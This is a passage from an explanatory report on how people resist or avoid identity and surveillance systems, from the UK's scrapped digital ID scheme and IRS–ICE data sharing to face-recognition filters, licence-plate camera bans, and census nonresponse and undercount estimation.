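Two days before that vote, Keir Starmer, then the British prime minister, announced a digital ID that people would keep on their phones. Global Government Forum's *MPs urge UK government to rebuild trust following digital ID launch ‘fiasco’* reports that he said nobody without one would be able to work in the country. The stated aim was to stop illegal working.

In an August 2025 Ipsos survey cited by Bangor University (2026), 57% supported a national identity card, though many worried about data security. A petition calling the digital ID plan a step towards mass surveillance then collected 2,984,193 signatures, according to UK Parliament's *Do not introduce Digital ID cards*. In a transcript from Westminster Brief, the MP who opened the debate on the petition that December called it the fourth most signed in the history of parliamentary e-petitions. The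 signatures showed ministers that the opposition was large, but signing takes little effort, so they do not show how many people would have refused the ID.

In January 2026 the UK government dropped its plan to require workers to hold a digital ID, which would instead be one of several ways to prove a right to work. It still planned to make digital right-to-work checks mandatory by the end of the Parliament, so workers could decline the ID but would have to undergo a digital check.

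The change had other causes besides public anger. According to a UK Parliament transcript, an MP argued to a Home Office minister in committee that compulsion could never have worked because of the common travel area, which lets British and Irish citizens live and work in each other's countries. The minister replied that ministers and officials had needed time to work through the problem.

The purpose of the ID changed too. By March, when an eight-week consultation opened, ministers were presenting it as a convenient way to access public services. In May they announced a bill to give it a legal basis, and Computer Weekly's *King's Speech paves the way for digital ID* mentioned gym memberships and parcel collection as possible private uses. People who feared function creep could now point to two changes of purpose before anyone had built the scheme.

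Parliament's Home Affairs Committee reported the same month, and its chair, Karen Bradley, called the original plans "nothing short of a fiasco". According to Computer Weekly's *Government digital ID launch was a fiasco, report finds*, the main safeguard the committee proposed was for MPs to debate and approve any significant expansion, so that the scheme would grow in steps Parliament controlled instead of expanding gradually without a check.

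There was also a dispute over who would supervise the scheme. Observers expected an external oversight board, but in June the Cabinet Office's *Business and civil society leaders brought together to help build digital ID* (2026) announced an advisory group to help the government deliver the system. In July a minister, James Frith, said the group's minutes would stay unpublished and declined to answer questions about its budget and how the government had chosen its members. The News International's *UK confirms digital ID watchdog will operate in ‘secret’, sparking backlash* (2026) calls the group a watchdog, but Frith said it made no decisions. A group that helps deliver a system, makes no decisions and does not publish its discussions is a weak check on that system, whoever its members are.

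The UK's digital ID scheme was dropped before anyone could see how it would work. On 18 July, when Andy Burnham was about to replace Starmer as prime minister, his spokesperson said Burnham would scrap the scheme and spend the time and money on priorities such as the cost of living. The official budget watchdog had estimated that the scheme would cost about £1.8 billion over three years, according to Reuters' *Next UK prime minister Andy Burnham drops digital ID scheme* (2026).

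Money is a doubtful explanation for the cancellation because the scheme had never been funded, as Dunlop and Rutter point out in *Andy Burnham’s ID card surprise is very unsurprising*, written for the Institute for Government, a think tank. They blame a secretive and rushed process. For example, ministers never explained why employers who already ignored paper documents would be more careful with digital ones. The backlash seems to have ended the compulsory element, but the cancellation was probably due as much to a confused plan and a new leader who had opposed the scheme from the start.

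Much of the UK's system for checking identity remains, even though the national digital ID scheme has been scrapped. The National Audit Office counts 275 private firms that offer identity checks for jobs, tenancies and criminal record disclosures. More than 13 million people had used GOV.UK One Login, the government's shared sign-in, by January 2026. A lawyer quoted in Biometric Update's *The UK national digital ID is dead* points out that work also continues on GOV.UK Wallet, an app for storing official documents. Employers must still carry out right-to-work checks, according to AFP's *UK's next PM scraps digital ID scheme* (2026), and Dunlop and Rutter presume that these checks will still become digital.

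The cancelled ID would not by itself have helped the housing agent described earlier find the right tenant in the records. The auditors distinguish three tasks: verifying that a person is who she says she is, matching her to the correct file in one system, and linking that file to her files in other systems. A reliable login only does the first. British offices use different numbers for health, tax, education and driving, and they often spell the same person's name differently.

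### How an optional system becomes hard to avoid

Malaysians have a compulsory identity card. In late 2023 their government added MyDigital ID, an optional way to sign in to online services with one verified account. Liang (2026) reports in *Malaysia and MyDigital ID* that by September 2026 it was becoming essential to more and more services, while technical problems tested public trust in it.

A government can make a digital ID effectively compulsory without ever ordering anyone to enrol. Suppose a licensing office accepts both its own old password and the new ID, but eventually drops the password because running two systems costs money. Then a tax office does the same, and perhaps a phone company. Each can truthfully call the ID voluntary, because nobody has to use its online service. But people who haven't enrolled now have to queue at a counter for each of these services, if the counters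 are still open. If they give in and enrol, a fault in the ID system can lock them out of all these services at once.

In Norway, banks rather than the state issue BankID, an electronic identity that the National Audit Office describes as the country's de facto national digital identity.

British petitioners asked for a legal right to live without a digital ID, free from "indirect compulsion". The government replied in March 2026 that it would legislate to make the scheme voluntary, according to Parallel Parliament's *Protect the Right to Live Without a Digital ID*. This would not rule out indirect compulsion, because a law saying that nobody must enrol does not oblige a landlord or a clinic to accept other proof of identity. India's experience after 2013 suggests that even court orders may not prevent such compulsion once officials have started building services around an ID number.

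### Stopped or absorbed

Timing is the clearest difference between the schemes that were stopped and those that survived. The Australia Card, the Jamaican act, the first Swiss law and Starmer's digital ID were all stopped before general enrolment had begun, and the British scheme of 2006 was stopped after fewer than 15,000 cards had been issued. No office depended on them yet, so cancelling them disrupted almost nobody. When India's judges ruled in 2018, the welfare system already relied on Aadhaar, and they restricted its use but let it continue. Kenya is a partial exception, because the courts stopped the cards after tens of millions of people had registered, but the government soon introduced another identity number.

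Timing may not be the real cause, though. A government can enrol a billion people partly because opposition is weak, or because many of them lack accepted proof of identity and want it. Many poor Indians were in that position, whereas most British people already had a passport or driving licence and had little to gain from another document.

Open compulsion also helped opponents by giving them something definite to reject. British petitioners could oppose a "mandatory" scheme, and Jamaican litigants could challenge a criminal penalty. It is much harder to organise against forty separate offices that each retire an old password. Once a government makes a scheme voluntary, as in Jamaica and Switzerland, opponents lose their best argument, even if the scheme later becomes difficult to live without.

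People with little political power mostly did not escape identity systems. When Britain scrapped its identity cards in 2010, it kept biometric residence permits for foreign nationals, many of whom could not vote. It later replaced the permits with online records called eVisas. Big Brother Watch reports that some recognised refugees could not link their passports to these records, so they could not open a bank account or rent a home.

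## How have people avoided surveillance?

People who fear surveillance mostly avoid places that keep records. Clinics, for example, have no record of the patients who decided not to visit, so researchers have to rely on surveys or on drops in attendance, which may have other causes.

### System avoidance

In *Surveillance and System Avoidance* (2014), the sociologist Sarah Brayne asked whether Americans who have dealt with the police stay away from institutions that keep formal records. Earlier fieldwork suggested that they do. Alice Goffman had described a Philadelphia neighbourhood where wanted men avoided hospitals for fear of arrest, even for the birth of their children. This kind of fear had some basis. Under Operation Talon, people with outstanding warrants got a call asking them to come to the welfare office about a problem with their food stamps, or a bonus, and a sheriff's officer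 met them there. Police arrested more than 10,000 people this way between 1997 and 2006.

Brayne used a national survey that had interviewed 15,170 people when they were 18 to 26. Almost a fifth had been stopped by police, arrested, convicted or imprisoned. She compared them with the rest on three outcomes: going without medical care they thought they needed, having no bank account, and neither working nor studying. Hospitals, banks, employers and schools have to keep records about named people. She also looked at volunteering and religious groups, which people can usually join without showing identification.

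After adjusting for social background and for behaviour such as theft, drug use and gang membership, she found that people with police contact had 31% higher odds of going without care, 19% higher odds of having no bank account, and 31% higher odds of being out of both work and education. They did not differ significantly in volunteering or religious activity. Even people whom police had stopped but never arrested had 33% higher odds of going without care, about the same as people with convictions. But they were not significantly less likely to have a bank account or to be in work or education.

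Brayne also compared people who had been arrested, convicted or imprisoned with a matched group who had similar backgrounds and behaviour.

| Outcome | Arrested, convicted or imprisoned | Matched comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Went without needed medical care | 32% | 28% |
| No bank account | 41% | 30% |
| Neither in work nor in education | 16% | 13% |
| Did no volunteering | 75% | 75% |
| Took no part in a religious group | 84% | 82% |

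The differences in the last two rows are small enough to be chance.

People who get arrested may differ from others in ways that surveys don't record. Someone who distrusts all authority, for example, might get into trouble with the police and also never see a doctor. Brayne argues that such a person should avoid church groups too, but she finds no sign of that in the data. She also compares the same people several years apart, because a fixed trait such as distrust cannot explain why a person changes. Those who were arrested, convicted or imprisoned between interviews had 48% higher odds of going without medical care afterwards and 41% higher odds of having no job. The same comparison in another national survey found 90% higher odds of no longer having a bank account.

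Lack of money, rather than fear of surveillance, might explain why people who have had contact with the police avoid doctors and banks but still go to church. An arrest can lead to fines and a lost job, and church is free. Brayne adjusted for employment and health insurance but not for income. She also found no link between police contact and claiming food stamps. This counts somewhat against her theory, because food stamp offices keep detailed records and Operation Talon set its traps there, although hungry people may have accepted the risk. Employers also turn away applicants with criminal records, so some of the people out of work had been excluded from jobs rather than avoiding them.

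Nobody asked the survey respondents why they stayed away, and Brayne acknowledges that her data do not test the motive directly. Fear of records probably explains part of the gap. This explanation is most convincing for medical care, since doctors cannot turn patients away for having been arrested. Remster and Kramer (2018), in *Race, space, and surveillance*, used the same national survey and found that avoidance was not confined to men of colour, as the original fieldwork had suggested. According to The Society Pages, a sociology site, they also found that people the police had stopped were more likely to attend political rallies and contact officials.

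### When the tax office shares addresses

Brayne suggested that governments could reduce avoidance by keeping some records away from law enforcement. Her example was the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, which at the time did not share data with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports people. Many immigrants without legal status file tax returns, using a special tax number for people who cannot get a Social Security number. According to Brookings, a think tank, about 3.8 million returns for the 2022 tax year included one of these special numbers.

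In April 2025 the government reversed that policy, and the two agencies agreed to share addresses. According to TIGTA's *The IRS Provided Addresses for Nearly 47,000 Persons* (2026), a report by the Treasury's inspector general for tax, ICE asked about more than 1.2 million records and received addresses for about 47,000 people, or less than 4%. The matching was poor. To check whether ICE had supplied a valid address, the software looked only for a five- or nine-digit number that might be a postcode, so it accepted entries reading "refused to provide U.S. address" followed by a made-up code. The IRS then supplied the address that the person had apparently refused to give. The software also failed to match some records because one agency had written "Avenue" and the other "Ave".

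In November 2025 a federal court restricted further sharing, and the IRS says ICE has agreed not to use the addresses while lawsuits continue. In June 2025 the government had also given immigration authorities data on noncitizens enrolled in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. NPR's *New data sharing rules for Medicaid cause fears among patients* (2026) reports that this broke decades of explicit promises to patients. A court temporarily blocked the use of the data for immigration enforcement in the 20 states that had sued. But in September 2026, 53 members of Congress were still asking for the sharing to end, according to BKReader's *Congress Members Demand A Stop to Medicaid Data Sharing With ICE*.

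### What immigrants say, and what they do

Surveys suggest that more immigrants are avoiding public assistance. KFF, a health research organisation, and the *New York Times* surveyed immigrants in autumn 2025 (KFF, 2025). Among those who were probably undocumented, 46% said that in the past year they had avoided applying for help with food, housing or health care so as not to draw attention to their own or a relative's immigration status. The figure was already 27% in 2023, before the agencies began sharing data. Among all immigrant adults, it rose from 8% to 12% over the same period. About half of all immigrant adults, and 78% of the probably undocumented, worried that health providers would pass information to immigration authorities.

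Survey estimates of avoidance depend heavily on how the question is asked. When KFF asked immigrant adults whether they or their relatives had avoided medical care because of immigration concerns since January 2025, 14% said yes. When it asked those who had skipped or postponed care why, 19% of them, or 5% of all immigrant adults, mentioned immigration. More than three times as many mentioned cost or lack of insurance.

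Salhi, Rapaport and colleagues (2026), in *Trends in Emergency Department Visits Among Undocumented Patients*, counted visits to five Massachusetts hospitals in the 24 weeks before and after 21 January 2025, when the government had just withdrawn a policy limiting immigration arrests at places such as hospitals. Hospitals there do not record immigration status, so the researchers used patients with either no recorded insurance or a limited state plan open to undocumented people as a proxy. Adult visits in that group fell by 11.2%, from 16,666 to 14,799, and children's visits fell by 13.4%, while total visits to the same hospitals hardly changed. The records do not show why these patients made fewer visits.

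This is decent evidence that something kept these patients away, but some of them had probably left the area, voluntarily or not. It is weak evidence about the effect of data sharing, because the count ended on 7 July 2025, weeks after the Medicaid transfer and before the IRS had handed over any addresses. The patients were presumably reacting to the threat of arrest. The group's most urgent visits rose from 104 to 122, which would fit with people waiting until they had no choice, but the numbers are too small to be sure.

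Evidence from tax returns bears more directly on data sharing, but there is much less of it. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Worried about exposure to ICE, more immigrants hold off filing taxes* (2026), María José Solís, an accountant in Maryland, reports losing more than 550 regular clients, about 15% of her customers. Some had been deported, some had moved, and others had decided not to file. A new rule had also stopped many immigrant families from claiming a tax credit for their children, so they had less to gain by filing. In KERO's *Tax Season 2026* (2026), a preparer in rural California reports losing about a third of her clients, and says clients themselves told her they didn't want to give their address in case immigration officers came. These are only two businesses, so their losses may not reflect the country as a whole.

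Future enrolment figures will also be hard to interpret. Refugees and some other legal immigrants began to lose Medicaid eligibility on 1 October 2026 (Galewitz, Jones and Boyd-Barrett, *US Poised To Boot Legal Immigrants From Medicaid*, 2026). Any drop after that date will include both people who stayed away and people who were no longer eligible.

The fear affects far more people than the 47,000 whose addresses ICE received. Most people who decline to file are probably not on the list, but they cannot check. In 1983, Germany's constitutional court worried about the same effect on demonstrators.

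### When is it right to mislead a machine?

People who cannot avoid surveillance may instead try to make their data less useful. The best-known defence of this is Finn Brunton and Helen Nissenbaum's 2015 book *Obfuscation*. They start from an imbalance of power and knowledge. A company may know a great deal about a customer who has little idea what data it holds, and she often cannot refuse to provide that data without giving up a loan, a job or a phone. They call obfuscation a "weapon of the weak", borrowing from the title of Scott's earlier book about how peasants resist landlords.

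Brunton and Nissenbaum take seriously the objections that obfuscation is dishonest, wastes resources, lets some people free-ride on others who supply honest data, and pollutes information the public relies on. They judge each case by its ends and means. The person needs a legitimate purpose and should not have a less harmful way of achieving it. By this standard, random searches that confuse an advertiser are fairly easy to defend, but false entries in a disease registry are not. An imbalance of power is not enough to justify obfuscation, because a tax evader also faces a much stronger opponent. Most of the disagreement will be about which purposes count as legitimate.

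### Filters against face recognition

Even justified obfuscation may not work for long. In 2010 the artist Adam Harvey designed make-up and hairstyles, called CV Dazzle, that hid faces from the detection software of the time. Later software used a different method and could detect most of these faces. In 2020 researchers at the University of Chicago released Fawkes, which slightly changes a photograph so that a face-recognition system trained on it learns the wrong features. People downloaded it nearly a million times.

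A year later, Evani Radiya-Dixit and colleagues replied with *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*. A person alters a photograph once, before posting it, but a company that copies the photograph can try again with every new model, so the alteration has to defeat future models too. The researchers tested Fawkes and a similar tool, LowKey, and found that a company could overcome the protection on old photographs just by waiting for better models. A company with access to the filter could also train a model to resist it.

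Few people regularly use these photo-altering tools, as Lagogiannis, Agnew and colleagues observe in *AuraMask* (2026). One reason is that the changes can visibly spoil a picture someone chose because they looked good in it. AuraMask therefore produces filters that resemble popular Instagram ones, on the theory that people will accept an obvious change if they like it.

A recognition system turns each face into a list of numbers and treats two pictures as the same person if the distance between their lists is below a set threshold. An AuraMask filter aims to alter a picture enough to push that distance above the threshold. Lagogiannis and colleagues tested this by comparing photographs with filtered copies, which would match every time without the filter. With the best filter, a black-and-white one called Moon, three recognition models still matched 1%, 8% and 10% of the pairs. The developers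 had not trained the filter against the third model, so some of the protection carried over to an unfamiliar system. On the same test, LowKey left 97%, 97% and 47% of pairs matched.

The results are weaker than they look, for three reasons. First, the version of Moon that worked well was different from the one people liked. It was trained against two models at once, and such filters sometimes distort noses or add ghostly features around the subject. The 630 people in the acceptance study rated a milder version, which was trained against one model and hardly affected the other two. Second, protection fell when both photographs carried the same filter, which a company could arrange by filtering its own reference picture. Third, the three models date from 2015 to 2019, so the tests do not resolve the objection about future models.

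Lagogiannis and colleagues reply that critics are applying the wrong standard, because an individual facing a government cannot expect a guarantee. A filter may still delay identification, provide cover, let her deny that she was hiding, or express a protest. Delay is useful to someone who needs to stay unidentified for a few weeks, but much less useful to someone who could face deportation in ten years over a photograph posted today. Deniability and protest also conflict, much as open and secret boycotts did in West Germany. If a filter looks like a matter of taste, its user can deny that she was hiding, but nobody can count her as a protester.

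(Large groups can also coordinate false or altered data to damage a model itself, which is a different aim from hiding one person.)

### Towns that turned off the cameras

A driver has even fewer options than someone posting a photograph, because the law requires her to display a number plate. Flock Safety, an American company, supplies cameras that photograph passing cars and store the plate, time and place in a database that police can search. Opponents of these cameras have therefore gone to city councils, which usually sign the contracts.

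Evanston, Illinois, ended its contract with the camera company Flock in August 2025, after a state audit found that federal border officers had been able to search Illinois data. The company took down most of the cameras, then put them back without permission, and the city covered them up. By October 2026 the number of cities dropping Flock was rising fast, according to *The Number Of Cities That Have Dropped Flock Camera Contracts* (Chemello, 2026).

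Abuses and mistakes seem to have moved city councils more than general arguments about privacy. San Diego's council voted unanimously in November 2026 to end its Flock contract. Several members had changed their minds around the time it emerged that a police officer might have used the cameras to track a domestic violence victim (PANA, *San Diego City Council votes to end Flock contract*, 2026). Columbus, Ohio, will let its contract expire on 25 December after a year of misuse allegations (Focal News, *Columbus City Council Closes Door on Flock License Plate Reader Contract*, 2026). In *My City Just Banned Flock After I Was Wrongfully Stopped* (2026), the motoring journalist Joel Feder describes how four police cars boxed him in by mistake three months before his city acted.

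Other councils acted when a contract came up for renewal. In Fort Wayne, Indiana, members voted 8–0 to stop using the cameras after weeks of study and public comment, as Green reports in *Fort Wayne City Council rejects Flock camera contract* (2026). Renewal dates help campaigners because supporters have to win a vote to keep the cameras.

Opponents of identity schemes mostly succeeded before a system was in general use, but San Diego and Columbus gave up cameras that police were already using. Cameras may be easier to give up because switching them off inconveniences the police but doesn't interrupt people's benefits and bank accounts, as switching off an identity number can.

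Unlike individual tactics, a council vote protects every driver who passes through, including those who have never heard of Flock, and nobody has to give up a doctor or a bank account to benefit. Better software cannot undo that protection, because the pictures it would analyse were never taken. But a later council can sign a new contract, neighbouring towns and private businesses may keep their own cameras, and the vote does not by itself erase copies of searches already made.

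A city may also continue the surveillance with a different company. In September 2026, the council of Albany, California, considered replacing Flock's cameras with a smaller set from Motorola. It rejected those too, partly because of concerns about immigration enforcement, according to *Flock is out* (Aleksey, 2026). Most of these votes are only a few months old, so it is too early to say how many will last.

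Local politics also has limited reach. No city council could have stopped the IRS from giving addresses to ICE, and the immigrants who have the most to fear from that decision cannot vote in federal elections.

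## Who withdraws, and how does that distort the data?

A person who stays out of the records also changes the figures that officials use to make decisions about people like her. The size of the error depends on how many people are missing and how much they differ from those who remain. Statisticians call this error nonresponse bias. For an average, or a percentage such as the share of people who need help with their rent, the formula is:

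bias = (1 − r) × (respondents' mean − nonrespondents' mean)

Here r is the response rate, so 1 − r is the share of people who did not answer. The true mean is the average of the two groups' means, weighted by group size. Subtracting it from the respondents' mean gives the expression above.

Suppose a city of 100,000 people runs a survey on housing need and 90% answer. Of the 90,000 who answer, 10% need help, which is 9,000 people. Of the 10,000 who don't, 30% need help, which is 3,000 people. So 12% of the city needs help, but the data shows 10%. The formula gives the same gap, because 0.1 × (10% − 30%) is −2 percentage points. The data leaves out 3,000 of the 12,000 people in need, or a quarter of them, which an official could overlook because the gap is only two points.

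The response rate alone therefore doesn't determine whether the data are good. If only half the city answered but need was just as common in the other half, there would be no bias. Surveying ten million people with the same pattern of nonresponse would still produce a figure of 10%, and officials would probably trust it more.

Researchers cannot get the nonrespondents' mean from the survey itself, so they have to use another source, such as a different set of records, a second survey or an experiment.

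### Who tends to be missing

The statistician Ludi Simpson drew on 90 replies from colleagues around the world in 1998 for *Statistical exclusion and social exclusion*. Most of the people missing from censuses and surveys were poor or had some special legal or cultural status. People with a low opinion of the government were less likely to take part, and people on the move were hard to find. Response was lowest among the unemployed, young men, people in poor housing and those in dense urban areas.

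The rich were also unlikely to respond to the census in parts of Hungary, Jamaica and the Philippines, among other places, especially where armed guards protected their homes. Some did not need public services and had other ways to influence the government. Israel's census undercounted both the Druze of the Golan Heights, who considered themselves Syrian, and settlers who were protesting against government policy. In Bangladesh, the census missed more women than men.

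The direction of the bias depends on what the figures are for. A survey that misses poor tenants will understate housing need, while one that misses a few very rich people can badly distort an estimate of total wealth. Simpson points out that a census that misses many of the poorest people is not a problem for British companies that sell to people with high incomes.

Linking records can make the gaps worse. Researchers in Newcastle wanted to understand why some pupils did badly at school, so they used addresses to link registers of exam results, later employment and attitudes. The keepers of each register had said it was complete. But the pupils whose records could be linked had done much better at school than those whose records could not, so the project lost the children it was meant to study. Simpson doesn't say why, though children who often move house would presumably be harder to match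 by address. The housing agent described earlier would have to link records in a similar way.

### The 2019 citizenship question trial

Most evidence on withdrawal comes from comparing groups that differ in many other ways. The United States has stronger evidence from a randomised trial of a census question that many people feared. In 2018 the first Trump administration announced that the 2020 census would ask whether each person was a citizen. The Census Bureau sent a trial census to 480,000 housing units between June and August 2019, and a random half received a form with the citizenship question.

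The bureau's first analysis, by Elizabeth Poehler and colleagues, found that 52.0% of households responded without the question and 51.5% with it, a fall small enough to be chance. The response rate fell by no more than 1.3 percentage points in any type of neighbourhood.

Brown and Heggeness (2024), in *Citizenship Question Effects on Household Survey Response*, reanalysed the trial by linking each address to tax, health insurance, benefit and other official records. These records described the people living there whether or not anyone had answered the form, so the researchers could see who had not responded.

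| Households | Response without the question | Response with it | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 52.0% | 51.5% | −0.9% (could be chance) |
| All members US-born and non-Hispanic White | 70.4% | 69.7% | −1.0% |
| A US-born Black member | 35.5% | 35.3% | −0.4% (could be chance) |
| A US-born Hispanic member | 40.8% | 39.4% | −3.4% |
| A noncitizen from Latin America with a Social Security number | 34.7% | 32.8% | −5.7% |
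| A holder of the special tax number | 27.5% | 24.4% | −11.1% |

The last row covers households where at least one person has the special tax number that many immigrants without legal status use. Their response rate fell by 11.14% in relative terms, or about three percentage points. The drop was still significantly larger than among White households after Brown and Heggeness adjusted for income, housing and family size.

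Black households were among the least likely to respond to either form, but the question made almost no difference to whether they responded. A group can have a low response rate for reasons unrelated to a particular fear, so the rate alone is a poor guide to which groups are hiding and what they fear.

Some households replied but left people out. The online form asked how many people lived at the address, then asked about each of them. The average number of people counted but not described rose from 0.033 per household to 0.046, an increase of 36%. In households with a special tax number, it roughly doubled, from 0.12 to 0.24. The citizenship question came after the other questions about the first person and before any about the second, so a respondent who reached it could decide not to describe anyone else. A comparison with official records also showed more people missing from these households'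 forms, although that result was only borderline with the same adjustments.

The share of people who abandoned the online form partway through also rose, from 1.1% to 1.7% overall and from 3.3% to 6.8% in households with a special tax number. It rose even in households of US-born White people, from 0.7% to 1.1%, perhaps because some objected to the question on principle.

### Why neighbourhood averages hid the effect

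The bureau classed a neighbourhood as "high noncitizen" if more than 11.1% of its residents were noncitizens. Most residents could still be citizens, who had little reason to fear the question, and their steady response hid the fall among their neighbours. Having a vulnerable person in the household affected response much more than living near one.

The most sensitive group, households with a special tax number, made up only 2.4% of the sample, so a three-point fall in their response rate lowers the overall rate by less than a tenth of a point. Anyone who saw only the overall rate would have wrongly concluded that the question was harmless. For the same reason, a national or citywide accuracy figure is weak evidence that a system works for a small group with a particular reason to avoid it.

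### Why surveys of intentions predicted more

Earlier studies had suggested much larger effects. In a 2018 survey by Matthew Barreto, 14.1% of Latinos willing to answer a census without the citizenship question said they would not answer one with it. Another survey predicted that participation among undocumented immigrants would fall by 55 percentage points.

Brown and Heggeness think part of the difference is that these researchers asked people to predict what they would do a year or two later. People are not very good at that, and saying no to an interviewer may also be a way to express disapproval. Some of the samples were also unusual. The survey that predicted the 55-point fall deliberately sought out Mexican immigrants. Only 28.1% of the people Barreto's team approached took part, so the team's survey had its own nonresponse problem.

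But the trial may also have understated what would happen in a real census. It took place with little news coverage, and opponents of the question apparently did not try to organise a boycott. The government dropped the question from the 2020 census while the trial was still running, which may have calmed people. Some of the most frightened may have ignored both versions of the form because they had heard about the question the year before. If so, the trial could not detect the question's effect on them. Response to another census survey gives this idea only weak support.

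The true effect in a tense political climate was probably larger than in the trial but much smaller than the surveys predicted. The trial is the better guide because it measured what people did.

Brown and Heggeness could describe only people who had a Social Security number or a special tax number, a limit that better analysis could not fix. The bureau knew of about 4.5 million people in official records in 2020 who had neither number. The study also could not describe people who appeared in no official records. A repeat today might miss even more people if immigrants have stopped filing tax returns since the tax agency began sharing addresses with immigration officers.

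### Who the 2020 census missed

The 2020 census went ahead without the citizenship question. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Census Bureau Releases Estimates of Undercount and Overcount in the 2020 Census* (2022) compares the count with the results of a large follow-up survey. In its estimates, a minus sign means the census counted too few people.

| Group | Estimated error in the count |
|---|---|
| American Indians and Alaska Natives living on reservations | −5.64% |
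| Hispanic people | −4.99% |
| Black people | −3.30% |
| Children under five | −2.79% |
| Men aged 18 to 29 | −2.25% |
| Renters | −1.48% |
| Homeowners | +0.43% |
| Non-Hispanic White people | +1.64% |
| Asian people | +2.62% |
| Whole population | −0.24% (could be chance) |

The national total was almost right because undercounts and overcounts cancelled out. The bureau estimated that the census failed to count 18.8 million people correctly, although it made up for some of them by filling in records statistically. It also counted other people twice. These errors will hardly affect officials who use the national total, but a city with many young Hispanic renters will look smaller than it is and may lose money and political representation for a decade.

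These figures mix refusal with failure to reach people. A man missing from the count may have hidden from the census-taker, lived in a converted garage that was not on the address list, or been forgotten by his landlady. Toddlers cannot refuse a census, so an adult must have left them off the form or never received one. The Hispanic undercount rose from 1.54% in 2010 to 4.99% in 2020. The pandemic and the fight over the citizenship question may each have contributed, but the undercount figures cannot separate their effects.

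### Estimating people who are on no list

To estimate how many people it missed, the bureau uses dual-system estimation, which biologists also use to count fish in a lake. It interviews a sample of households independently of the census and checks how many of the people it finds were also in the census. In the simplest version, the estimated population is:

N = n1 × n2 / m

Here n1 and n2 are the numbers of people on two lists, and m is the number who appear on both. Suppose the census in a small town lists 900 people, a later survey lists 800, and 720 are on both. The census counted 720 of the survey's 800 people, or 90%. If it also counted 90% of everybody else, its 900 names are 90% of the town, so the population is 1,000. The two lists contain 980 different people, which leaves an estimated 20 who are on neither.

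Now suppose another 100 people in the town avoid both the census and the survey. The two lists and the number of matches stay the same, so the formula still gives 1,000, although the population is now 1,100. The method works only if being on one list makes a person no more or less likely to be on the other. People who hide from officials violate that assumption because they have the same reason to avoid both. Statisticians call the resulting error correlation bias.

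People don't need to avoid every list for this to happen. In a town of 1,000, for example, each list might catch 95% of 800 relaxed residents but only half of 200 wary ones. On average, each list would then hold 860 names, with 772 on both, and the formula would give about 958. Applying it to the relaxed and wary residents separately would give the right answer, 800 plus 200. But censuses don't record how wary people are. Statisticians must use rough substitutes such as age, race and whether someone rents, and they can do so only if somebody has recorded them.

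Falsification pushes the estimate the other way. If 20 of the 720 people on both lists gave the survey a false name, clerks would find only 700 matches and the formula would give about 1,029. Clerical mismatches have the same effect. In a town with many avoiders and many false names, the errors could cancel out and leave an estimate that looks right by accident.

The bureau also checks the census using demographic analysis, which relies on birth and death records and estimates of migration, so it doesn't depend on households responding to the census or the follow-up survey. For children under five, its main estimate was an undercount of 5.4%, almost twice the follow-up survey's figure, as you would expect if some parents left the same child off both the census form and the survey. For the whole population, though, the estimates ranged from an undercount of 1.21% to an overcount of 0.22%,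 largely because nobody knows exactly how many people have immigrated. The method also assumes that parents register their babies.

### Births hidden from China's registers

For decades many Chinese parents had a strong reason not to register a birth, because under the one-child policy a family with an unauthorised baby could face a heavy fine. China's 2010 census reported about 118 boys born for every 100 girls, and researchers had long spoken of tens of millions of "missing girls", most of them lost to selective abortion, infanticide or neglect.

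Yaojiang Shi and John James Kennedy argued in *Delayed Registration and Identifying the "Missing Girls" in China* (2016) that many of the girls missing from China's population data were alive but unregistered. They compared the number of children born in 1990, according to that year's census, with the number of 20-year-olds in the 2010 census. Deaths should have made this group smaller, and few people move to China, but it had grown by about four million. The additional people included about a million more women than men. Parents or officials had apparently kept them out of the records as babies and registered them later.

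Families could not easily have hidden the extra children alone. Shi and Kennedy's interviews suggest that village officials often knew about these children and chose not to report them. The officials lived among the families and needed their cooperation, and reporting fewer births also pleased their superiors. Kennedy recalled a villager who introduced two of his children by name and called the middle one, a daughter, the one who did not exist.

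Researchers dispute how many of the missing girls this explains. The demographer Yong Cai challenged Shi and Kennedy's argument in a reply the following year. Selective abortion did take place on a large scale, but the growth of the 1990 group is hard to explain without hidden births.

The Chinese case is especially difficult for dual-system estimation because the person who creates the records can take part in the evasion. If the same village official keeps the birth register and helps with the census, a child he has agreed not to record will be missing from both, and comparing them will not reveal the omission.

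Some children can be missing from a birth register because their parents could not afford to register them, not because the family was hiding. Simpson describes Tisma, a Nicaraguan town of 10,000 people, where the deputy mayor and local students carried out their own census and found 500 children without birth certificates. Registering a child late cost about US$60, which was too much for the poorest families. The deputy mayor persuaded the council and the court to drop the charge and began handing out certificates. Waiving a fee solves that problem, but it would have done little for a Chinese family who feared punishment for having the child at all.

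### The next American census

The Census Bureau had planned a broad trial in 2026 to prepare for the 2030 census. The Congressional Research Service's *The 2026 Census Test* (2026) describes the original design, which had six sites with many hard-to-count residents and a nationally representative sample whose members could reply online, by phone or by post. The government then cut the trial to about 155,000 addresses in and around Huntsville, Alabama, and Spartanburg, South Carolina. People could respond on their own only online and in English.

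It also replaced the short census form with the American Community Survey, which takes about 40 minutes and includes a citizenship question. According to NPR (2026), the bureau told the White House that the form would "ask no questions of a sensitive nature", although its own earlier research had found that a citizenship question would probably reduce response among groups that already respond least.

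Residents of Spartanburg disagreed about how sensitive the census test questions were. Schneider (2026), in *Confusion and suspicion over 2026 census test questions in South Carolina city*, quotes people on a neighbourhood website who objected to questions about their health and mortgages, and one man who thought the test was a scam. The Census Bureau did not answer Schneider's question about response rates. Even good figures would be little help in judging the effect of the citizenship question, because every household got the same form, whereas the 2019 test allowed a comparison.

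The trial will also make it hard to tell refusal from poor fieldwork. In Spartanburg, 20 postal workers visited households that had not replied while delivering the mail. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Oversight Issues Observed During the 2026 Census Test* (2026) reports that in June the postal workers' census supervisors could not see their case notes or find out how long they had spent trying to get answers. Without that information, a supervisor who receives a report of no response cannot know whether anybody refused. *2030 Census* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, warns that the cuts make the bureau more likely to settle the design of the 2030 census without accurate information.

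On 10 September 2026 the bureau published a proposal to change whom the census counts. The Census Project's *Mayors, Businesses, Bishops, and Six Former Census Directors* (2026) summarises the main changes. The government would no longer count noncitizens without permanent residence (a green card) when it divides seats in the House of Representatives among the states. A person's home would be where she lawfully spent the most days between 3 January and 1 April, with tax records as supporting evidence. The census would not ask about race, ethnicity or sexual orientation. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the bureau also suggested asking about citizenship.

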